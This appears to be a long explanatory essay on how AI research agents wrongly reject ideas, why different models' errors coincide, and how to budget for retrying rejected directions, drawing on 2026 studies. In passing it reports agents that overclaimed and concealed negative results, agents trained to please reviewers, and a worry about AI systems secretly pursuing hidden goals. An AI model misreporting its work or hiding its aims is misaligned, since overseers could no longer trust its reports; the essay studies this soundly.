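These results count against simply hiding agents' verdicts from each other. The messages that can spread a mistaken rejection can also spread its correction, if an agent has the evidence for it. In these simulations an agent always did, because observations arrived whatever the agents believed. Hallgren and colleagues note that their agents did not choose experiments and that both theories remained available throughout, so the simulations did not test the benefit of keeping a theory that currently looks worse. Their work supports recording how strong the case against a research direction is, instead of deleting the direction from the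 list. It does not estimate how much an organisation would gain by continuing to fund that direction.

### Who supervises the whole portfolio?

The simulated researchers choose between two or three theories, whereas a laboratory has to divide its budget among many directions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that people are poorly placed to check such decisions. Their May 2026 paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examines plans to have AI agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. They are especially concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

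Steering a body of research includes deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A person can check whether an agent's code runs, but no comparable test shows whether the agent was right to drop a direction. If developers train agents on human approval of these decisions, the agents will learn to make choices that look sensible to reviewers. The remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers do not notice.

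Bowkis and colleagues also argue that research by AI agents may be more correlated than human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training processes. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident in the system's safety.

With the figures from the earlier example (a 10% prior, 60% power and a 5% false-positive rate), ten independent negative reports would reduce the chance that an idea works to about one in 50,000. If all ten agents used the same faulty code and so always got the same result, the chance would still be about 4.5%, as it was after the first report. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how strongly agents' errors coincide, so their argument supports the claim that shared errors make repeated negative reports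 weaker evidence, but does not show how much weaker.

Their main worry is that a developer will combine flawed research into an overconfident safety assessment and release an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals. This also differs from losing a good research direction, because the developer accepts something it should have rejected, whereas an organisation that relies on a wrong negative verdict rejects something it should have kept. The two errors can be connected, for example if a laboratory abandons a method that would have revealed the hidden goals, but most abandoned directions have no such consequence.

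The errors also differ in how people can correct them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that later research or experience exposes mistakes in most fields, but they argue that alignment cannot rely on this, because the experience that exposes an overconfident safety assessment could itself be a catastrophe. Retrying an abandoned direction is usually safe and may take no more resources than the first attempt, but the negative verdict removes the reason to retry.

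## How often AI agents wrongly conclude that an idea fails

The case for acting on shared negative results depends partly on what share of rejected ideas would have worked. The earlier examples could only calculate this share from assumed figures. Several studies from 2026 show how agents come to reject ideas on poor evidence, but none measures the share.

### Rejecting an idea after one run

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs in which agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. The agents used 18 models and worked without human help or internet access, in some cases for about eight days. They started with a training recipe that took 3,290 steps to reach a validation loss of 3.28, a measure of the model's error on text it has not seen. The best claimed human result was 2,600 steps. Most of the improvements were changes to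 the optimizer, which adjusts the model's weights at each step.

Each training run starts with a random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the model's initial weights. Runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with slightly different losses, a variation known as seed noise. Because of this noise, an agent could claim a record only if its recipe's average loss across eight seeds was below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average was 3.28 would pass by luck only about one time in a thousand.

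This rule protects against false positives, but the agents could reject an idea on as little evidence as they liked. Prime Intellect found that weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after testing them on one seed. They also treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad, and discarded small gains that could not set a record by themselves. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a way of rescaling the optimizer's updates, because of bugs in its own scaling code.

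One seed is too few to judge a small improvement. The margin in the eight-seed rule implies that the loss from a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013. Suppose an idea lowers the loss by 0.001 on average. If an agent runs the old and new recipes once each, on different seeds, the new one will look worse about 29% of the time. This falls to 17% with three runs of each and 6% with eight. An agent that requires a clear improvement will reject the idea even more often.

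An agent needs to know how large the noise is to decide how many training runs it needs. Prime Intellect's instructions gave an estimate that was slightly too high, so an agent that trusted it could have dismissed some real gains as luck. The agents measured the noise themselves in 62 of about 100 agent runs, and most of the best results came from these runs. In 42 runs they also found that the loss changes slightly even when the recipe and the seed stay the same, because graphics processors (GPUs) don't repeat a calculation exactly. This variation is much smaller than seed noise, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on the same seed and detect smaller differences without extra training runs.

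In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and used eight only when their own noise estimate justified it. They also went back to some ideas they had rejected earlier. In the results table, the best run by Claude Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, compared with 3,160 for Grok 4.5. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the gap is probably not just luck. Prime Intellect attributes such gaps mainly to how the models ran and interpreted experiments, since nearly all of them found similar ideas. But it did not count how often models wrongly rejected an idea, so it is unclear how much of the gap those errors explain.

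### Faults in the agent's own test

Two of the published traces show how much an agent's conclusions can depend on whether it suspects its own code. In one, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro considered PSGD, a type of optimizer. Before committing to a full training run, it simulated several versions on a small artificial problem. Its first target was mathematically impossible, and its revised code then erased the quantity it was trying to measure. After another revision, one version failed in a numerical routine, and the agent never ran the last two versions. It then lowered PSGD's priority.

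The agent had learned almost nothing about whether PSGD would train the model faster. PSGD might not have helped, and skipping a resource-intensive test of a doubtful idea can be sensible.

Kimi K3 handled a similar problem better. Its first run with another optimizer, SOAP, ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the usual optimizer. The agent reproduced the failure on a simple problem with a known answer instead of rejecting SOAP at once. It found that SOAP was moving almost at right angles to the direction that would have reduced the error. The agent traced this to stored statistics that no longer matched the optimizer's coordinates, corrected the code and trained the model again.

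Fixing the bug lowered the loss to 3.57, so the bug had caused about 82% of SOAP's apparent deficit against the usual optimizer. SOAP was still much worse, and the agent rejected it. This negative report is far more convincing than one based on the first run. The remaining gap is about 200 times the seed noise, so chance cannot explain it, although a second bug or poor settings still could.

### Two questions that agents closed too early

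Optimizer experiments have a clear score and return results quickly, which is not true of much research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a Princeton-led team (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on less well-defined problems. The team used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and a separate GPU budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

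The lower score went to a paper about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent looked for a signal inside the model that would warn when new data no longer resembled the data the model was relying on. It dropped one hypothesis after another as its experiments failed, and decided to write a paper reporting a negative result. It settled on this conclusion 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

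The agent tested only six statistics of its own design before concluding that the inside of the model offered no usable signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's reviewer, a second agent that saw only the finished paper, had made the same objection: "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

The agent therefore had the right criticism and the means to respond to it. It went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject", and finished with 59% of its language-model budget unspent. But both agents in the study tended to answer fundamental criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This makes a paper more honest, but it doesn't test the ideas the agent has already dropped. A shared memory that stored only the headline would also lose the caveats.

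The other paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results, and never tried the other two. The agent had also intended its main finding to be that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training, but it gave this up after an early test showed no effect. It then replicated the negative result on models of several sizes.

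The agent's reviewer later objected that this result was nearly true by definition, because the agent had trained the models on a harmless tone and then looked for harmful actions. If the reviewer was right, the test had almost no power, and repeating it on larger models could not have helped.

Both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues had seen this problem in trial runs, so they told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. The rule did not solve the problem. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same failures.

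These rejections don't show that the abandoned ideas work, because the reviewers said only that the evidence did not support the conclusions. Nguyen's own paper was still unpublished in August 2026, so outsiders could not compare its findings with the agent's. The reviewers also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach. Still, the study is good evidence that an agent can reject a whole research direction after a few failed tests, even with plenty of budget left.

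Better programming would not have prevented this. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem except one bug in the software they ran on. EvoScientist's agents, by contrast, mostly failed to produce working code for the proposed method. As agents become better programmers, poorly designed tests could account for a larger share of the remaining false negatives.

### Missing a finding that is already known

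A false negative is easier to recognise when the right answer is known in advance. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from 30 published studies of language models but withheld the methods and conclusions. Four agents attempted each question three times and recovered, on average, 37% to 49% of the published findings, depending on the agent.

A language model then traced each error to the stage of research where it arose, and team members checked its classifications. Wang and colleagues report the share of errors from each stage on the project's website.

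| Stage | Share of errors | How an agent can miss a real effect at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 73.6% | It leaves out an important control, or investigates a different question |
| Analysis | 17.8% | It runs the right experiment but overlooks a trend in the data |
| Execution | 5.6% | It tests too few examples, or stops before running the experiment |
| Implementation | 3.0% | Its code fails to extract the answers, so every method scores zero |

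These shares may include false claims as well as missed findings. Implementation's share is small partly because most of these experiments send questions to an existing model and need only fairly simple code. When Wang and colleagues added tasks that needed more computation, implementation and execution became the main sources of failure. The bugs in Prime Intellect's optimizer experiments fit this pattern.

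One of the FIRE-Bench questions was whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The published study found that it did so more often for white patients. In one run, an agent wrote five versions of each of 100 patient records, changing only the race label. Its program could read only 182 of the 500 answers. The differences between groups in those answers were not statistically significant, and the agent concluded that GPT-3.5 did not favour or disadvantage any group in this setting.

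The agent had far less data than the original researchers, whose design called for 8,000 reports, ten for each of 200 patients under each of four race labels. It also noted that its instructions had probably encouraged GPT-3.5 to ignore race. Either problem could hide a real effect. But the agent's average cost estimates were slightly lower for white patients, the opposite of the published pattern, so more data of the same kind might not have corrected the conclusion.

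The share of findings an agent recovers is an imperfect measure of the power of its tests. An agent can miss a finding without reporting that it is false, for example by answering a different question, and that would not lead anyone to abandon the idea. Some of the published findings could also be wrong. If the share did equal the power, the FIRE-Bench agents would fall between the 20% and 60% rows of the earlier table on rejected ideas.

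The agents were also old by late 2026 standards. Most of the experiments ran in August 2025, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have improved, but perhaps less at the stages that matter here. The later benchmark paper *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* reports that more advanced models are better at identifying the relevant variables, but still have trouble choosing a method of analysis and drawing valid conclusions.

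### Are false successes the larger problem?

There is also evidence that agents more often make the opposite error, concluding that an idea works when it doesn't. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 tasks based on published research in seven scientific fields, producing 800 complete records of attempted projects. Experts identified 45 types of failure, and a judging agent then looked for them in the reports, code, logs and data. On a sample of 50 projects, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

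In 78.1% of the projects, the judge found that the agent had overclaimed and concealed negative results. In 82.5%, the agent had noticed a serious flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. Failures to change the plan were much rarer, at about 3% of all the failures found. They include both stopping too early and persisting with an approach that has failed.

In FIRE-Bench, only 37% to 52% of the agents' claims matched the published findings, and most of the unsupported claims either contradicted those findings or were irrelevant to the question. This is another reason for checking agents' successes first.

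But the 78.1% figure doesn't show which error is more common, because it is the share of projects with at least one instance of overclaiming, not the share of claims that were false. Overclaiming is also easier to detect. A judge can find it by comparing the report with the files the agent left behind. To find a false rejection, someone has to build the rejected idea properly and test it again, which the judge was not asked to do. Fei and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing in the record can reveal a hypothesis the agent never considered.

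One of their case studies shows what such a count can miss. An agent had to estimate hidden physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average improvement over a reference method. It did well on most of them, but a fluid flow problem pulled its average down to −2.03. Earlier attempts had raised the score on that problem from −56.5 to −12.1. The agent correctly identified it as the most important problem, made one more attempt, and decided that the available data did not allow a better result.

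The agent then spent its remaining effort on a problem where it was already ahead, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by only 0.07, the same gain it would have got by raising the flow score from −12.1 to about −11.7. Fei and colleagues call this misallocated effort. It may also be a false negative, but nobody has tested whether the data really were the limit.

The two errors can occur in the same project. An agent that has wrongly rejected four ideas may be more likely to exaggerate the result of the fifth. If it then leaves the four failures out of its report, readers won't know to re-test them.

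Which error is more common may depend on how people set up the work. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented results. Instead, the agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative ones. Both Kirgis's and Fei's studies included Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. The review process may explain it, since Kirgis's agents received many rounds of harsh review, whereas Fei's reviewed their own reports at the end of a single run. Critical review may discourage false successes but also make agents more inclined to report cautious negative results.

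The behaviour of the strongest models in Prime Intellect's experiment gives more support to acting on negative reports. If agents learn to measure noise, repeat borderline tests and repair their own code, false negatives should become rarer. Yet Claude Opus 4.8, which did better than most models in that experiment, still gave up too early on open-ended questions. Repeating a test is also easier when it is short and has a numerical score. An agent that needs a week of computing for one run may not have enough compute to repeat it with a second seed.

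Most untested ideas probably fail, and even a careless test will reject those correctly, so the present evidence doesn't justify assuming that an agent's negative reports are usually wrong. But the evidence counts against treating all negative reports alike, because a crash, a single run and a test repeated after a repair provide very different amounts of information.

### How to measure the missing number

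Researchers could begin to estimate the false-negative rate from the traces that Prime Intellect has published. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, so researchers could take an idea that contributed to a verified record in one run and look for other runs in which an agent tried it and gave up. After checking that the idea also helps in those agents' recipes, they could use the share of attempts that were abandoned as their estimate. It would probably be too low, because it would leave out ideas that no agent managed to build correctly.

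Measuring the share of rejected ideas that work would require new experiments. Researchers would draw a random sample of rejected ideas, including those that an agent dropped after a crash. Programmers who had not seen the agent's code would implement each idea again, check their code on simple problems and tune the settings. They would then compare the result with the recipe the agent was using when it rejected the idea. If 4.5% of rejected ideas work, as in the first worked example, a sample of 200 would contain about nine. The 95% confidence interval would then be roughly 2% to 8%, which would exclude the 15% and 26% that the earlier table gives for less favourable conditions.

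The new tests would need a strict standard of proof. With a 5% false-positive rate, nearly ten of the 191 ideas that don't work would pass by luck, about as many as the ideas that do work. With a rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of false positives is 0.2. But a strict standard makes small improvements harder to confirm. For an 80% chance of confirming a reduction in loss of 0.001, researchers would need about 52 runs with the idea and 52 without it, if every run used a different seed. They could reduce the number of runs by comparing recipes on the same seed, as some of the agents did, or by looking only for larger improvements.

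An organisation should record why its agent rejected each idea. If most of the wrong rejections followed crashes, it could easily avoid many of these rejections by not counting a crash as a negative result. If most followed experiments that ran correctly but could not have detected the effect, it would have to examine the design of each test, which takes much more work.

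## What happens when many AI agents make the same mistake

To predict how many good research directions it will lose, an organisation needs to know whether its agents' errors tend to occur together, as well as how often the agents wrongly reject an idea. Suppose each test misses 40% of the ideas that work, as in the earlier examples, and the organisation tests five directions that work. It will lose two of them on average. If the errors tend to occur together, though, it might usually lose one or none and sometimes lose all five, instead of losing about two each time.

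Tests can go wrong together in two ways. Several agents may test the same good idea and all wrongly reject it, which makes repeating a test less useful. Or agents may test different good ideas and wrongly reject them all, which can end every research direction in a portfolio at once. If all the agents misunderstand how to scale one optimizer, repeated tests of that optimizer will fail, but tests of a new way to filter training data will not be affected. If the script that scores every experiment is faulty, both kinds of error will occur.

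### One flaw behind several failures

A simple model describes both cases. With probability *c*, a common cause such as a bug in shared code makes every test miss. Otherwise, each test misses independently with probability *q*. The probability that all *k* tests of working ideas miss is

c + (1 − c)qᵏ

Suppose a shared mistake makes every test miss a working idea with probability *c* = 0.25, and otherwise each test misses it independently with probability *q* = 0.2. One test then misses the idea 40% of the time, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. Three tests all miss it 25.6% of the time. If the tests were fully independent and each missed 40% of the time, all three would miss it 6.4% of the time. More tests hardly help, because the probability that they all miss cannot fall below 25%.

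In the earlier example, one negative report lowered the chance that an idea works from 10% to about 4.5%. Three independent reports would lower it to 0.8%, but three that share the common cause would lower it only to 3.2% (assuming that false positives remain independent). Someone who wrongly treats the reports as independent will underestimate the idea's chance of working by a factor of about four.

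Now suppose the organisation tests five different working directions once each, and the same flaw can affect them all.

| Working directions lost (of 5) | Probability if tests are independent | Probability with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 25% |
| 1 | 26% | 31% |
| 2 | 35% | 15% |
| 3 | 23% | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% |

The average loss is two directions in both columns, but the chance of losing all five rises from 1% to 25%.

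The effect of a common cause depends on how many of the five directions the organisation needs. If it needs only one to succeed, for example because all five are ways to solve the same problem, the common cause lowers its chance of keeping at least one from 99% to 75%. If it needs all five, as it might for the parts of a single system, the common cause raises its chance of keeping them all from 8% to 25%. Research is usually closer to the first case.

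Losing all five would not look unusual, because if only one idea in ten works, 59% of groups of five contain no working idea. The flaw would be easier to detect in a longer record. At these rates, 100 tests produce about 12 or 13 positive results without the flaw, and 4 or 5 with it. An organisation might notice such a drop, but only if it had started keeping records before the flaw appeared.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) made a similar distinction in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical study of algorithms that learn to classify cases from examples. They asked how often classifiers trained on the same data all get the same case wrong. Sometimes the errors come from random choices during training, so running the algorithm again may give a correct answer. In other cases, the data contain no examples of a rare group, and every classifier makes the same mistake about its members.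 The algorithm then needs new data, because running it again would repeat the mistake. For research agents, the equivalent of the missing examples could be a faulty metric or a gap in what the underlying model learned.

### How many independent tests a group is worth

Researchers often summarise shared errors with an effective number, which is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the actual group. For *N* judges, it is

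N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The formula follows from how averaging reduces variance. Averaging *N* independent errors divides their variance by *N*, but correlated errors cancel out less, so the variance falls by less. As the group grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judges are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

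The common-cause example has this correlation. Two tests both miss a working idea 28% of the time, 12 percentage points more than if they were independent. If the two tests always agreed, the excess would be 24 points, so *r* is 12/24, or 0.5. Ten such tests are worth about 1.8 independent ones.

However, the effective number describes averages, as an appendix to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains. It does not determine the chance that every test misses. In the example, the common cause is either present or absent. If the risk of a miss varied more gradually between occasions, the same correlation of 0.5 could give a 17% chance of losing all five directions instead of 25%.

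In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the effective number of independent forecasters among agents that bet on the answers to questions. Ten agents, all running on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, chose true or false and traded on their choice. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the group grew from 5 agents to 40, and the market was no more accurate than a single agent.

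The agents could see the market price before they traded, so they may have influenced each other. But Begin and colleagues also ran four small models separately, without a market. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Making the models' output more random reduced the correlation without removing it.

They traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer evaluators prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. This supports the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that shared training could make AI research more correlated. These figures may overstate the problem, though, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests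 popular misconceptions that many models could have learned from the same texts.

Other tasks have given similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 language model configurations checked labels for online shopping data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, and the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

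All nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and the annotators were divided on some items, so some of these errors are debatable. Unanimity may be even less informative when agents discuss a question first. Ding and colleagues warn that agents who exchange views before reaching a verdict can lose the independence that made their disagreement useful.

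If these correlations also held for research, we could use them to estimate how much a repeat test might find. When a test that misses 40% of working ideas has missed one, a second test with correlation *r* has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6*r* of missing it too. The table applies this formula to the 40 working ideas that agents missed in the earlier example of 1,000 ideas.

| Second test | Correlation with the first | Chance that it also misses | Ideas recovered (of 40) |
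|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 40% | 24 |
| Different model | 0.40 | 64% | 14 |
| Same model | 0.68 | 81% | 8 |

Shared errors therefore make a rejection less trustworthy, even after several tests have confirmed it. But they also make it more wasteful to repeat rejected experiments with the same model, which strengthens the case for spending that money on new ideas.

### Models from different developers

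A company might hope to avoid the problem by using models from several developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models make different mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%.

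Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies. If that pattern continues, better research agents could make fewer mistakes but share more of the mistakes they still make.

This measure doesn't translate directly to negative reports. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but there is only one wrong verdict about an idea that works, so two agents that are both wrong necessarily agree. The relevant measure for research is how often both agents are wrong.

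Another of Kim's experiments more closely resembles the rejection of research ideas. It simulated firms that each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected from random rankings. Some of those applicants presumably deserved to be rejected, as most failed ideas do. But the result shows that applying to 20 firms can give an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

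*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reported even higher correlations for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each from a different developer, estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

The events had already happened, so the models might have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.77 for the full set. But this filter would miss outcomes that only one or two of the models had learned.

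A larger problem is that Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. Each model's error on a question includes the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the questions resolve as "yes", and two forecasters independently choose random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research rather than from the same questions. The study is therefore weak evidence that the three models reason alike.

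Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This result could matter more for a portfolio because such a bias affects many different questions. If research agents had a similar bias towards reporting no improvement, it would endanger working ideas in every direction at once.

### A shared flaw or a hard question?

Two testers can make correlated errors without sharing any flaw, because some ideas are harder to test than others. Suppose half of all working ideas are easy to test and half are hard, and two unrelated testers each miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each tester misses 40% of the ideas overall, and both miss the same 25%, which gives a correlation of 0.375. The studies above found correlations in the same range, from 0.34 to 0.40, between different models.

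Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined this problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. Earlier studies had compared the models' agreement with a baseline that accounted for differences in accuracy. Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing to account for the difficulty of each question as well. On the leaderboard where Kim and colleagues had found 60% agreement, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the new baseline predicted.

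But this method has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, they found almost no excess correlation. They found more when they added models from other developers. On the second leaderboard, which had a more varied set of models, they found two groups that matched the models' developers more closely than their strengths. Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the shared error there was real.

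A baseline that is flexible enough can provably account for any pattern of agreement, so the data alone cannot determine how much agreement is excessive. Researchers need some other reason for choosing a baseline.

Kohli measured each item's difficulty independently of the models, by how much human annotators disagreed about it. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the correlation between models' errors from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the models' shared error. However, an item can be easy for people and hard for every current model, and whether that is a hard item or a shared flaw is partly a matter of definition.

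The definition does not change the forecast for repeated tests of one idea, since the tests miss together either way, but it does affect the remedy. If an idea is hard for anyone to implement, a new tester will probably struggle too, and the organisation may need a longer and more careful test. If only the current models misunderstand it, a different tester could succeed quickly.

The distinction matters much more for different directions, because one idea being hard to test does not make an unrelated idea hard to test. If difficulty explained all of the correlation, five unrelated directions would still fail independently, and the chance of losing them all would be 1%, not 25%. Most of the studies above compare models on the same question, so they give good reason to doubt that repeated tests are independent, but they don't show that an organisation is likely to lose many directions at once.

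### The same faults in separately written code

Experiments with code are closer to what research agents do. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, then combined programs for the same problem by majority vote. With three programs, voting improved reliability only 43% as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and with five, 44% as much. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference.

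Failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to conflict with Kim's finding that more accurate models share more errors. The two studies measured different things, and neither directly predicts how stronger research agents will behave. Nogueira and colleagues also discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, so their results provide little evidence about whether models produce unusable code for the same ideas, a common problem for the agents in EvoScientist.

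*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers who worked separately had made many of the same mistakes. Coding agents wrote 48 acceptable versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on the same million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent. The agents came from several developers and wrote in three programming languages, but versions by different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

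Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but these versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake caused errors in two of the program's fifteen launch conditions.

Research directions that look unrelated could fail together if they depend on the same calculation, software library or measure of success. OpenAI's agents, for instance, usually failed at complex inference code, so an organisation that relied on them could lose several directions that need such code. Such shared dependence is the best available reason to expect losses across directions, but it applies only to directions that share a component, and nobody has measured how many do.

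Repetition still helped despite shared faults. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among every group of three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very unreliable version, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

### What agents conclude about research

These correlations come from general-knowledge questions, forecasts, judgements about text and short programs, not from agents deciding whether a research idea works. It would therefore be wrong to put 0.40 or 0.68 into the formulas and treat the result as an estimate for a laboratory.

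The closest evidence suggests that AI agents' research conclusions vary a good deal. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data, with the quantity to estimate fixed in advance. On all three datasets, independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports similar disagreement on a single task, where even the way a program broke ties when sorting could change which records it used.

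If verdicts reverse this often, another run provides some new information. But according to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the study of many analysts also found that the choice of model and the persona in the instructions shifted the conclusions, even in methodologically sound runs. An organisation that gives all its agents the same model and instructions could therefore push them all towards the same verdict. These studies measure only how much runs disagree, and a reversal does not show which run was right.

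Prime Intellect saw differences in how models ran their experiments, which suggests that at least some execution errors differ between models. A second model might therefore find an improvement that the first missed because of a bug. But the models' ideas were similar, and none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Re-testing cannot recover a direction that no agent proposed.

Existing data could help show how often repeated tests share the same mistake. Each FIRE-Bench agent attempted every question more than once, so researchers could count how often two attempts missed the same finding, both for the same agent and for different agents. Fei and colleagues gave all their systems the same tasks, so their records could show whether the systems make the same kinds of mistake on the same task.

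Two of these counts are enough to fit the common-cause model. If one test misses 40% of known effects and two tests both miss 28%, then *q* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.25. Adding a third test would check the model, which predicts that all three miss 25.6% of the effects. This *c* would reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as shared flaws, so it would not apply to other research directions.

Measuring losses across directions would take a new experiment. Researchers could give each of 20 groups of agents five unpublished ideas that the researchers already know work. Agents within a group would share code, metrics and a failure memory, as they would in a real organisation. If errors were independent and each test missed a working idea 40% of the time, the chance that two or more groups would lose all five ideas would be only about 2%. With the common cause from the example, it would be about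 98%. The groups would need different models and separately written code. Otherwise, one flaw could affect all 20, and the experiment would amount to a single observation.

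## Keeping a small budget on rejected directions

If an organisation treats negative reports as provisional, it moves most of the money elsewhere but always keeps some chance of retrying a rejected direction. The simplest way to do this is to set an exploration floor, the small reserved budget mentioned earlier.

A floor would have helped the agent in the earlier example, which abandoned a better method two times out of three. If the agent had kept using the new method in at least one decision out of twenty, it would eventually have learned that the method succeeds 60% of the time, not 50%. If the method had succeeded only 40% of the time, the floor would have led to about one fewer success in every 200 decisions.

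### Choosing which direction to try again

A fixed minimum budget for rejected directions still has to be divided among them. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows why choosing at random is wasteful. Suppose an agent has tried option A 1,000 times with 600 successes, option B 1,000 times with 400 successes, and option C five times with two successes. An agent that always takes the best-looking option will probably stay with A forever. If it reserves some trials for a random choice between B and C, half of those trials go to B, which is almost certainly worse than A. C deserves more of the trials, because five results reveal very little about it. In a research portfolio, B is like a direction that has failed many sound tests, and C is like one that an agent dropped after a single run.

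Thompson sampling avoids this waste by trying each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's possible success rates. It draws one rate at random from each distribution, tries the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the result. In the example, the agent would choose A about 82% of the time, C about 18% and B almost never. C gets a large share because its success rate is so uncertain.

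The method is named after William Thompson, a Yale pathologist. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), Thompson traced it to an interest in "problems of research planning". He saw "no objection to the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" until more data arrive, which is close to the idea of a provisional verdict.

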